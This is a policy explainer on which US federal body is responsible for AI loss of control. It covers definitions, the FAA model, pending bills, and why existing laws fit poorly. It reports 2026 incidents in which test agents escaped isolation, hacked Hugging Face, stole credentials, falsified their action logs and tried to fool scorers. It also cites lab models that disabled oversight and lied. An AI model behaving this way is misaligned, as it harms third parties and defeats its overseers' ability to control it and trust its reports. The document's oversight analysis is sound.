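# Who in the US government is responsible for AI loss of control?

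## What is loss of control, and what makes a federal agency responsible for a risk?

The United States usually handles a dangerous technology by putting an agency in charge of it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees aircraft and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration oversees cars, each under laws that Congress wrote for the purpose, so responsibility for their safety is clear. No agency has an equivalent role for artificial intelligence. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now offer AI agents, systems that plan and carry out long tasks on computers with little human supervision. Researchers have warned that such a system might act against its developers' intentions and defeat their attempts to stop it, a danger usually called loss of control. Several bills before Congress in 2026 would establish who in the federal government is responsible for preventing or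 responding to loss of control, but none had become law by early December.

### Misalignment, self-replication and loss of control

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues ends, or uses means, that its developer and users did not intend. Developers train a model on examples and feedback instead of writing out its behavior line by line, and they cannot fully predict what it will learn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI, gives a harmless example. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, people's feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing them that it was right without making its answers more accurate.

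Self-replication means that an AI system makes working copies of itself without authorization. It must copy both its code and its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a laboratory study in which researchers presented code and weights to a model as its own, and the model copied them to new servers. Outside a laboratory, a model would also have to obtain machines to run on. The report judged in February 2026 that models could not reliably get past obstacles such as cloud computing companies' identity checks. That judgment predates the incidents of summer 2026, and the accompanying test results came from two models that were already well behind the best.

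Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Suppose a company tells an agent to keep a service running, and the agent copies itself to rented machines in several countries and keeps working after the company revokes its passwords. Engineers delete the copies they find but cannot tell whether they have found them all. In this example, misalignment is the cause and self-replication is the means, but neither alone determines whether people have lost control. The coin-collecting agent was misaligned, but its makers could switch it off whenever they liked. A system can also escape correction without copying itself. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then gave false accounts of what they had done.

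Experts disagree about how severe a situation must be to count as loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models has a lower threshold: people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025). *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies the term whenever developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin (2026) criticizes writers on the subject for seldom establishing what control is. Chin's own account starts from how people set and achieve goals. Under this account, people can lose some control to systems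 far below superintelligence, and have been able to for a long time.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree, using a scale from the AI safety group Apollo Research. The lowest level, "deviation", is harm that falls short of national consequences. "Bounded" loss of control means severe damage that people can still contain, with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control is permanent. If a legislature adopted the widest definition, a chatbot that gets around one of its guardrails would count, and the responsible agency would receive more reports than it could handle. A law that covered only strict loss of control would give the agency its powers too late for them to help.

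Experts also disagree about how likely the severe cases are. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies three conditions that would all have to hold. A system would need the capability to undermine human control and a propensity to use it, and someone would have to deploy it where it had the opportunity. For example, an agent with access to cloud computing accounts can create new machines for itself, but a customer-service chatbot cannot. The danger therefore depends partly on the company that trains a model and partly on whoever decides what to connect it to.

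Misuse is a different problem because the system does what its user wants and the user intends the harm, as when a criminal has a model write malicious software. Ordinary malfunctions are also different, such as when a model invents a fact or an agent loses track of a long job and fails to finish it. Misalignment is a malfunction in a broad sense, since the system does not operate as anyone intended, but a misaligned system, unlike one with an ordinary fault, may conceal what it is doing or resist shutdown. These categories can overlap. Someone could deliberately instruct a system to escape control, and an attacker can hide instructions on a website that make an agent act against its user.

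### What makes an agency responsible

A federal agency is fully responsible for a risk when it has a mission that covers the risk, legal authority over the people who create it, money and staff to use that authority, and a duty to act. The FAA has all four for aircraft.

Under Casemine's copy of *49 U.S.C. § 40101*, the aviation policy section of the US Code, the FAA's Administrator must treat safety and security as "the highest priorities in air commerce". Under a neighboring section, published on the government site govinfo, the Administrator must also encourage the development of civil aviation. The agency therefore promotes the industry it polices, but Congress ranked safety and security above promotion.

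The FAA exercises its authority by issuing certificates. The aviation safety chapter, in the 2011 edition on govinfo, lists several kinds. A type certificate covers an aircraft's design, a production certificate covers its manufacture, and an airworthiness certificate covers the individual plane, which may not carry passengers without one. Because the FAA can refuse a certificate, it has power over a manufacturer long before any accident.

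The FAA can't issue reliable certificates without engineers who can judge a design and inspectors who visit the factory. Congress funds these jobs through yearly appropriations, and the FAA employs tens of thousands of people. By comparison, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models and was recently renamed with a title built around "Super Intelligence", has $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

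The word "shall" is what gives the FAA Administrator a duty to act. In the text that CustomsMobile, a legal reference site, checked in March 2026, the Administrator "shall promote safe flight of civil aircraft" by setting minimum standards for design, construction and performance, among other things. An Administrator who set no standards would be failing to do what the law requires, whereas "may" would have left that choice to the Administrator's discretion. The list of standards now includes cybersecurity, which was hardly a concern when Congress created the agency in 1958, so a law of this kind can cover a new hazard without the need for a new agency.

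An agency can be responsible for a risk and still handle it badly. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, the FAA grounded the plane in March 2019, later than the authorities in China and Europe, and investigators faulted the way it had certified the design. Even so, the FAA was accountable for the certification and had the power to ground the plane.

An agency with only some of the four is in a weaker position. One bill of November 2026, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would set up a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the board could find out what went wrong and recommend changes but could not regulate anyone, so it would have a mission without authority. Conversely, an official may have a power that no law requires anyone to use, and may find good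 reasons to wait.

### Where an agency's powers come from

Washington can hand out tasks by several routes, and they differ in how long the result lasts.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Congress, by passing another statute, or a court that finds it unconstitutional |
| Executive order | The president, relying on the Constitution or a statute | The same president or any later one, and in some cases Congress |
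| Presidential memorandum | The president, usually to direct particular agencies | The same president or any later one |
| Voluntary agreement | Government and companies, by consent | Either side, by walking away |

An authorizing statute creates an agency or program and sets out what it may do. Executive orders and memoranda are harder to tell apart. Presidents use both to direct the executive branch, and the Constitution mentions neither, as the Congressional Research Service (CRS) report *Executive Orders: Issuance, Modification, and Revocation* points out. Both are fragile because the next president can direct the branch differently. The CRS report *Executive Orders: An Introduction* calls executive orders flexible and powerful but potentially impermanent, and adds that Congress may cancel the legal effect of an order that rests on power it delegated to the president.

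A statute binds the president too. The Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?, & More from CRS* quotes the Congressional Research Service's explanation, written shortly before the first Trump administration took office, that a president can revoke a predecessor's orders at once but cannot "single-handedly repeal or amend statutes". Regulations that agencies write under a statute are harder to undo than orders but easier to undo than statutes, because an agency can repeal them but normally has to go through a public procedure to do so.

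On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced. He could change the government's vocabulary by order, but not the definition of artificial intelligence in the US Code. The order therefore applied that definition to the new term and gave his science adviser 60 days to propose new wording to Congress, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*.

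A president's order can supply only part of what makes an agency responsible for a risk. It can give the agency a mission and instruct its officials to carry it out for as long as the order stands. But the agency's money and its authority over private companies must come from law. If no statute lets the agency inspect a model or halt its use, the president cannot grant that power by order.

Voluntary agreements avoid the problem because companies consent to them. Under President Biden, leading AI companies agreed to share details of their models with the government, and in September 2026 President Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a new pact. The Associated Press reported in November that his administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. A company that breaks its promise may be embarrassed, but the pact itself does not authorize any agency to penalize it.

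### Bills that expire in January

After the House and the Senate pass the same text of a bill, the president can sign it into law, let it become law without a signature, or veto it. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Any bill that has not become law when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and a member of the next Congress would have to reintroduce it.

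Bills to put an agency in charge of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, will lapse if they don't pass before the new Congress begins. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wants the House to pass his AI Kill Switch Act in the "lame duck" weeks between the November election and the new Congress, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that it was still in committee on 26 November. Lieu introduced it in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Another House bill, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, covers oversight of frontier AI. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, was reworking it in November and might go ahead without her Republican co-sponsor.

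A reintroduced bill will face a different Congress. Democrats, many of whom campaigned on AI, won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to control the committees and the calendar, but short of the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate and well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto by President Trump. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) sees openings for bipartisan legislation but calls its scope and timing uncertain because of these vote requirements.

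### The question

Several parts of the government already handle part of the problem. CAISI tests models. The Department of Homeland Security helps protect the information technology sector through its cybersecurity agency, a role that one of the November bills would write into statute. In October, the Justice Department set up a task force whose stated targets are foreign states, criminal organizations and others who misuse AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. President Trump has also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate them all, and it has 120 days to report to him on AI risks. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports Trahan's objection that Congress has not authorized the force's strategy.

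None of these bodies has a mission, legal authority, resources and a duty to act that all cover a developer losing control of an AI system. Should Congress give one of them all four or create a new body, and what would it have to write into law in either case?

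## What happened when AI agents went beyond their limits in 2026, and who in Washington acted?

AI agents repeatedly went beyond their instructions in 2026, and the federal response suggests who in Washington handles such cases today. In the most serious case, agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reportedly told the FBI about the break-in before OpenAI realized its own agents were responsible. Over the following months, federal agencies checked their own websites and published voluntary advice, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed a broad inquiry into AI companies, and members of Congress demanded answers. OpenAI itself decided when to stop and restart its tests and training.

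### The Hugging Face breach

The trouble began in May, according to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. OpenAI meant its agents to work in isolation from one another, but some began leaving notes on an internal service that supplied them with software. By 26 May some had used the same service to reach the internet without permission, and a team at OpenAI noticed around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to a test of the models' hacking skills and advised that the test could continue. The test ran until the service failed on 4 July. OpenAI then took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July.

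The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it with some of its usual safeguards switched off to see what the models could do at full strength. On 8 July agents found a new way onto the internet. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold material related to their tasks, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into its systems. They ran their own commands on 41 of the "workers" that process its datasets, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and copied four private code repositories.

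Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system, but the company did not know whose model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, while investigating an alert on its own network, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored. It told Hugging Face that day and announced its role on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

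Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible and tried to get a passing score anyway. OpenAI had first described the break-in as an attempt to obtain test solutions, but the investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

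The agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They also researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. The findings have limits, partly because OpenAI set the period under review, which left out the events of May and the later activity on its own network. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable", to read the enormous volume of records. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report, although METR says the unmarked cuts took out nothing important to its conclusions.

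### Was it a loss of control?

The breach was clearly a case of misalignment, but whether it was also a loss of control depends on the definition. It was not under the *International AI Safety Report*'s narrow definition, because OpenAI was able to regain control. By 23 July OpenAI had reported that it had shut down all work with the responsible family of models and locked away their weights, although on 29 July it found and shut down one version it had overlooked. The group of attackers grew because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July and these found the message board, not because the agents replicated themselves.

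The case for calling this a loss of control is much stronger under a broader definition, based on whether developers can reliably steer a system. OpenAI did not try to stop the attack on Hugging Face because it did not know about it. On 19 July, after OpenAI's first repairs, agents running on a different internal model found access material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's internal software service.

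The breach is weaker evidence about the products OpenAI sells. The company says the safeguards on its public models would have detected this behavior. The model that carried out most of the breach was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. But that gives lawmakers a reason to look at internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of a model inside the company, because a law that applied only to publicly released models would not have covered the prototype.

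The agents used largely familiar methods. They stole credentials and moved between connected systems, as human hackers do, but they worked faster and did not tire. Most of the security specialists interviewed for Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) did not think such agents had made existing defenses obsolete. One of them, who works for a company that sells security products, informally guessed that the odds of a comparable incident in a federal system were seven in ten.

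### Other incidents, including on federal websites

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organizations during tests. According to Anadolu Agency, the tests dated back to April and Anthropic had set them up incorrectly. SiliconANGLE describes the targets as two websites and a cybersecurity company's internal systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, Reuters reported, and several other AI companies have announced incidents of their own.

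OpenAI's agents had also used a German wiki as a message board. When a moderator discovered the messages in June and began deleting them, the agents created backup pages. Researchers later counted nearly 20,000 posts. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 7 September that the researchers' work suggested OpenAI had known about the activity by June, but that the company did not disclose it for weeks. Two days later, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the activity had spread to other sites.

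OpenAI said it handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, for which it had an established process, and it disclosed its role the day after making the connection. It saw the wiki activity as another example of misalignment that its research had already described. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider industry had a standard for reporting misalignment, and that it was working on one with dozens of government regulators. This difference matters for anyone designing a reporting law, because the same kind of behavior could become public within a day or stay private for months, depending on how the company classified it.

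On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had notified dozens of third parties, including universities and government bodies, about unexpected activity by its models, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. Financial Express' *OpenAI pauses AI model training second time in 3 months* reported that OpenAI confirmed its agents had visited the websites of the Commerce Department's Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and said it had informed both. In the SEC's case, an agent had taken public information and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked.

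Agents also found developer keys for retrieving data from the Department of Education, but gathered only public information. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack one of the department's websites. OpenAI has not confirmed this. The SEC said no nonpublic information was involved, and the Department of Education found no sign of any effect on its website or databases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

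These incidents were much less serious than the Hugging Face breach, but they are the ones OpenAI is known to have reported to federal agencies. It notified the agencies as owners of affected websites, much as it notified the universities. The incidents took place over the summer, and OpenAI made them public only in late September. Neither the SEC nor the Department of Education oversees AI developers, so each could check its own systems but had no particular role in finding out why the AI agents had misbehaved.

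### Who in Washington knew about the breach

The FBI seems to have been the first federal agency to hear about the Hugging Face breach. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it had reported the attack to "law enforcement agencies", but did not name them. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI came forward, according to CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*. The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether it had opened an investigation. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained inaccuracies but would not specify them.

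It is less clear whether OpenAI itself told the government about the breach. Representative Greg Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, asked the company in August whether it had shared information with law enforcement or any government agency. He wrote on 2 September that the company had named none in its reply. The account of the initial response in OpenAI's technical report mentions outside lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike and the affected businesses, but no federal agency. OpenAI may still have contacted one privately.

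Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026), a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to OpenAI that the break-ins could be a federal crime. The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes unauthorized access but does not require anyone to report it. Lawyers disagree about whether it covers a developer whose agents hack someone without being told to. Johnson (2026) reported in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that existing laws and regulations might offer no clear answer.

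### What federal bodies did

A month before the breach, the Commerce Department showed that the government could act quickly against a model when it had a suitable power. It imposed export controls on two Anthropic models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on one of them. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably verify users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later in June, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The worry was what people might do with the models. Restricting foreign customers' access would have been little help against agents that OpenAI was running inside its own company.

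In October, three months after the Hugging Face breach, Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency led a group of agencies in publishing guidance that urges developers to isolate their test environments more strongly and prevent models from escaping. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) called it the government's most detailed advice on the subject. The guidance directly addresses the weakness behind the breach, but it is voluntary. Before it was published, neither CISA nor CAISI appears to have commented publicly on the breach.

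The FTC has stronger legal tools. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach. The FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices and lets the commission demand documents and testimony. If a company refuses, the commission can ask a court to enforce the demand. It could, for example, act against a company that misled customers about its safety measures. But it has no power to inspect and approve a model before the developer runs it.

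Members of Congress began by writing to OpenAI. Casar asked how often the company's models had gained unauthorized access to the internet and whether it had identified everything the agents did in July. Blumenthal asked for a list of all incidents in which agents had escaped containment and an explanation of why OpenAI had released a new model that it described as harder to monitor. He set a deadline of 24 September. But companies do not have to answer letters from individual members, and Casar had already complained that OpenAI's first reply left many of his questions unanswered.

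Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was in a better position to press for answers because he chaired a subcommittee. In early September, he opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach. Such investigations rest on Congress's constitutional power to gather the information it needs to legislate. Committees can subpoena documents and testimony, but they cannot fine a developer for a breach or order it to stop a test.

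On 30 September Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the AI Futures Project, asked Congress to require developers to share their incident logs with third parties. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wanted independent researchers to have the same access as a developer's employees. Either measure would make the government less dependent on what companies choose to disclose. Hawley focused on liability, and he and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced plans for a bill to penalize developers whose agents hack others.

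Democrats will be able to issue their own subpoenas when they take control of both chambers in January. They have signaled that they will examine AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, according to Lau and colleagues. In November a bipartisan group of House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When AI systems malfunction, the caucus plans to quickly use its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out what went wrong. But a caucus is an informal association and cannot compel a company to hand over evidence.

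## Why do existing regulatory laws not fit an AI system that acts on its own?

Federal laws cover hacking, unsafe products, dishonest business practices and dangerous materials. But Congress wrote each law for a particular kind of wrongdoer or hazard, and an AI system that acts on its own can fall outside them all. Officials may be able to punish a company after its system causes harm, but they have no clear power to step in earlier.

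Suppose an American developer uses an unreleased model internally to write software. The model finds a login in a stray file and uses it to copy its own code and weights to an American hosting company's servers. No employee told it to do this. The copies have not deleted or stolen anything, and nobody has been injured. Someone in government would presumably want to order the developer to stop running the model, keep its records and help the hosting company find every copy. None of the six laws below clearly allows a federal official to give that order.

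### What each law requires

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers entering someone else's computers without permission, which is what the model did. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that a person who knowingly broke in this way would be committing a crime, but that the question is harder when an AI agent does it. The closest provision in the U.S. Code applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and thereby "recklessly causes damage". Prosecutors can't charge software, so they would have to charge the developer or its employees, and only after the model had entered the servers. Recklessness is enough for the damage, but the access must be intentional, and nobody at the developer intended it. Prosecutors might also struggle to prove damage, which the act defines as an impairment to data or systems, because a few extra files on a working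 server may not qualify.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission can order companies to stop selling dangerous consumer products, such as flammable toys, and to recall them. The Consumer Product Safety Act defines a consumer product as any "article, or component part thereof, produced or distributed" for sale to consumers or for their personal use. In the example, the developer has not sold the model or given it to the public, and the hosting company never asked for it. The commission would have nobody to order, because there is no sale to stop and no customer to notify. Even if the developer later released the model, it could argue that software on its own is not an "article".

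Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce", is a better fit. If the developer had assured customers that its models could not leave its own systems, the FTC could accuse it of deception without proving that anyone meant the model to escape. If the developer had made no such promise, the FTC would have to show that the developer's security practices were unfair, meaning, among other conditions, that they caused or were "likely to cause substantial injury to consumers". The FTC would not have to wait for an injury, but it would have to show that one was likely even though nobody yet knew what the copies would do. It could ask a federal judge to restrain the developer while its case was pending, but the judge would consider how likely the FTC was to win.

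The Atomic Energy Act lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission act much earlier, long before anyone misuses nuclear material. Nobody may "acquire, own, possess" or transfer special nuclear material, such as plutonium, without authorization. The commission can add materials to this category, but only if they are "capable of releasing substantial quantities of atomic energy". Model weights are not, so the commission would have no power over anyone in the example at any stage. Congress could write a similar licensing law for weights, but inspectors would find them harder to track than plutonium. A model can copy its weights and leave the originals in place, so nothing would be missing from storage.

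Laws for particular industries also let regulators act before harm occurs, as the FAA does when it certifies an aircraft. These laws usually depend on what a product is for. For example, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers articles "intended for use in the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment, or prevention of disease". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already reviews some medical software, so being software would not exempt a model. But the developer intended this model to write code, not to treat patients, fly an aircraft or drive a car. If a copy reached a hospital and interfered with a medical device, the FDA could deal with the device's manufacturer, but it would have no authority over how the developer had trained or contained the model.

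The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) gives presidents broad powers against foreign threats. After declaring a national emergency over a threat that originates mainly outside the United States, a president can block or prohibit dealings in "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest" (quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, 2026). In the example, an American company built the model and the copies are on another American company's servers, so a president would have no obvious basis for giving either company an order. If a foreign company owned the servers, the president could try to restrict dealings with it, but the government would still have to explain why a threat that began inside an American company counted as foreign.

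### Why an agency cannot simply stretch its statute

An agency might try to solve the problem by reading its statute more broadly. The Consumer Product Safety Commission could argue, for example, that the unreleased model is a "component part" of the chatbots that the developer will sell. For 40 years after *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), judges generally had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, even if they would have read it differently.

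The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Courts must now use their "independent judgment" about whether an agency has stayed within its authority, and may not defer to the agency just because a law is ambiguous, according to SCOTUSblog's summary of the case. A judge could still find the commission's argument about component parts convincing. But if the judge thought Congress had meant the parts of finished goods, the commission would lose, even if its policy was sensible.

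Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly leave a decision to an agency. If a law told an agency to decide which AI models were dangerous enough to need a license, a court would check that the agency had stayed within that instruction, rather than decide for itself which models were dangerous. The ruling therefore matters most to agencies that rely on old or vague statutory language.

The major questions doctrine also limits broad readings, because it requires an agency that claims a power of great economic and political significance to point to clear authorization from Congress. In the leading case, *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had statutory power to determine the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants, and the Supreme Court refused to read those words as permission to force a nationwide move away from coal. An agency that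 used a consumer protection law to license frontier models or shut them down would be claiming a comparable power over a major industry under a law that doesn't mention AI.

The doctrine came up again in February 2026, when the Court ruled on President Trump's tariffs. He had taxed goods from almost every country under IEEPA, which lets the president "regulate" importation. The Court held by six votes to three that the act does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts found it significant that no president had used the act for that purpose in its half century. An agency that claimed authority over AI models under a decades-old statute could face a similar objection.

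However, the six justices in the majority disagreed about the major questions doctrine, as Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) explains. Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined the parts of Roberts' opinion that relied on it. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the ordinary methods of interpreting a statute were enough. Roberts also wrote that the doctrine has no exception for emergency laws, but that passage had only three votes, so it does not bind lower courts.

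This disagreement probably wouldn't help an agency that tried to stretch a domestic law to cover AI. The three dissenters, led by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, wanted to exempt foreign affairs from the doctrine, but all three had voted with the majority in *West Virginia*, which concerned domestic regulation. The justices who saw no need for the doctrine in the tariff case still concluded that the president had claimed more power than the words of the statute allowed. An agency would therefore face much less legal risk if it relied on a law that explicitly covered AI models.

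The tariff ruling is less of an obstacle to a president using IEEPA to cut off foreign access to a model. The Court described blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as ordinary uses of the act, and it declined to define the full extent of the power to regulate importation. For the self-copying model, the bigger problem would still be the lack of a foreign threat or foreign property.

Agencies can sometimes apply old laws to new things. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a federal rule that treats some gun-parts kits as firearms. The Gun Control Act of 1968 already covered weapons that people could readily convert to fire, and the Court found that at least some of the kits fit this description. The FTC would be in a similar position if it sued a developer for lying about its safety measures, because the ban on deception covers false claims about any product. Its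 position would be much weaker if it used the same ban to require a license for every large training run.

### The case that existing law is enough

Critics of new legislation can reply that no statute needs to be stretched to cover AI systems, because the law already covers the companies behind them. A developer chooses how to train a model, which safeguards to use and what to connect it to, and can be taken to court over those choices. "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company," said Aaron Rieke, a former FTC official, at an October panel that Keith (2026) covered in *Panel*.

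Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. A company therefore can't avoid responsibility for its software the way an employer sometimes can for a worker on a private errand. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's claim that its website chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer. The decision does not bind American courts, but they might well take the same approach.

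Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, argue that prosecutors could already use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against some AI developers. They write that a company may have recklessly disregarded a known risk if it deliberately disables a model's safeguards, asks it to exploit security flaws and leaves it connected to outside networks. They rely partly on *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which a court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. In a 2021 case, a judge allowed a claim against Porsche to proceed after a remote update to a car's software caused unintended damage. But Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has yet decided how to assess intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

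States have already started to use their own laws. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI after the July breach to find out whether its safety controls had violated consumer protection law, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. Florida has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to bar the company from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law.

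California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought his own case on 16 November. He accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and calls its conduct a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also wants $2,500 for each violation the state proves. OpenAI says the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

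Most of these theories would be weaker against the developer of the self-copying model. A company's leaders can be careless without committing a crime, and the precedents involve more deliberate conduct. Morris released his program onto the network himself, and Porsche meant to send its update. In the example, nobody sent the model anywhere. The developer also had not turned off the model's safeguards or asked it to hack anything, so the recklessness theory that Cohen and colleagues propose would be much harder to prove than in the Hugging Face case.

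A civil lawsuit would have different problems. A negligence claim generally requires a legally recognized injury, and nobody in the example has suffered one yet. A product liability claim requires both harm and a product. The AI LEAD Act, proposed by Senator Josh Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, would address the second requirement by classifying AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. But a company would still be liable under the bill only if its system caused harm.

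The hosting company might have a claim for the cost of finding and deleting the copies. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act counts the expense of responding to an offense as a loss, and a victim who loses at least $5,000 can sue for compensation and a court order against the violator. But the company must first prove a violation, which again raises the question of intent. It could not avoid that question by accusing the developer of carelessness, because the act rules out suits over "negligent design or manufacture" of software.

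California's nuisance theory fits the example best. It is meant to stop a danger to the public, so a judge who accepted it could order the developer to change how it contained its models before anyone was hurt. But the state filed its case four months after the Hugging Face breach, using published reports and a subpoena. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told state officials it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a developer kept quiet about an escape from its internal systems, an attorney general might never know there was a case to bring.

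The supporters of existing law are right that AI companies have no general immunity, and the prospect of large damages should encourage them to be more careful. That incentive is limited, because a developer cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Participants in the October panel discussed mandatory insurance based on the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 to cover nuclear accidents. Insurance would make victims more likely to receive compensation, but it would not give a federal official the power to stop the model in the example.

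### The AI Agent Accountability Act

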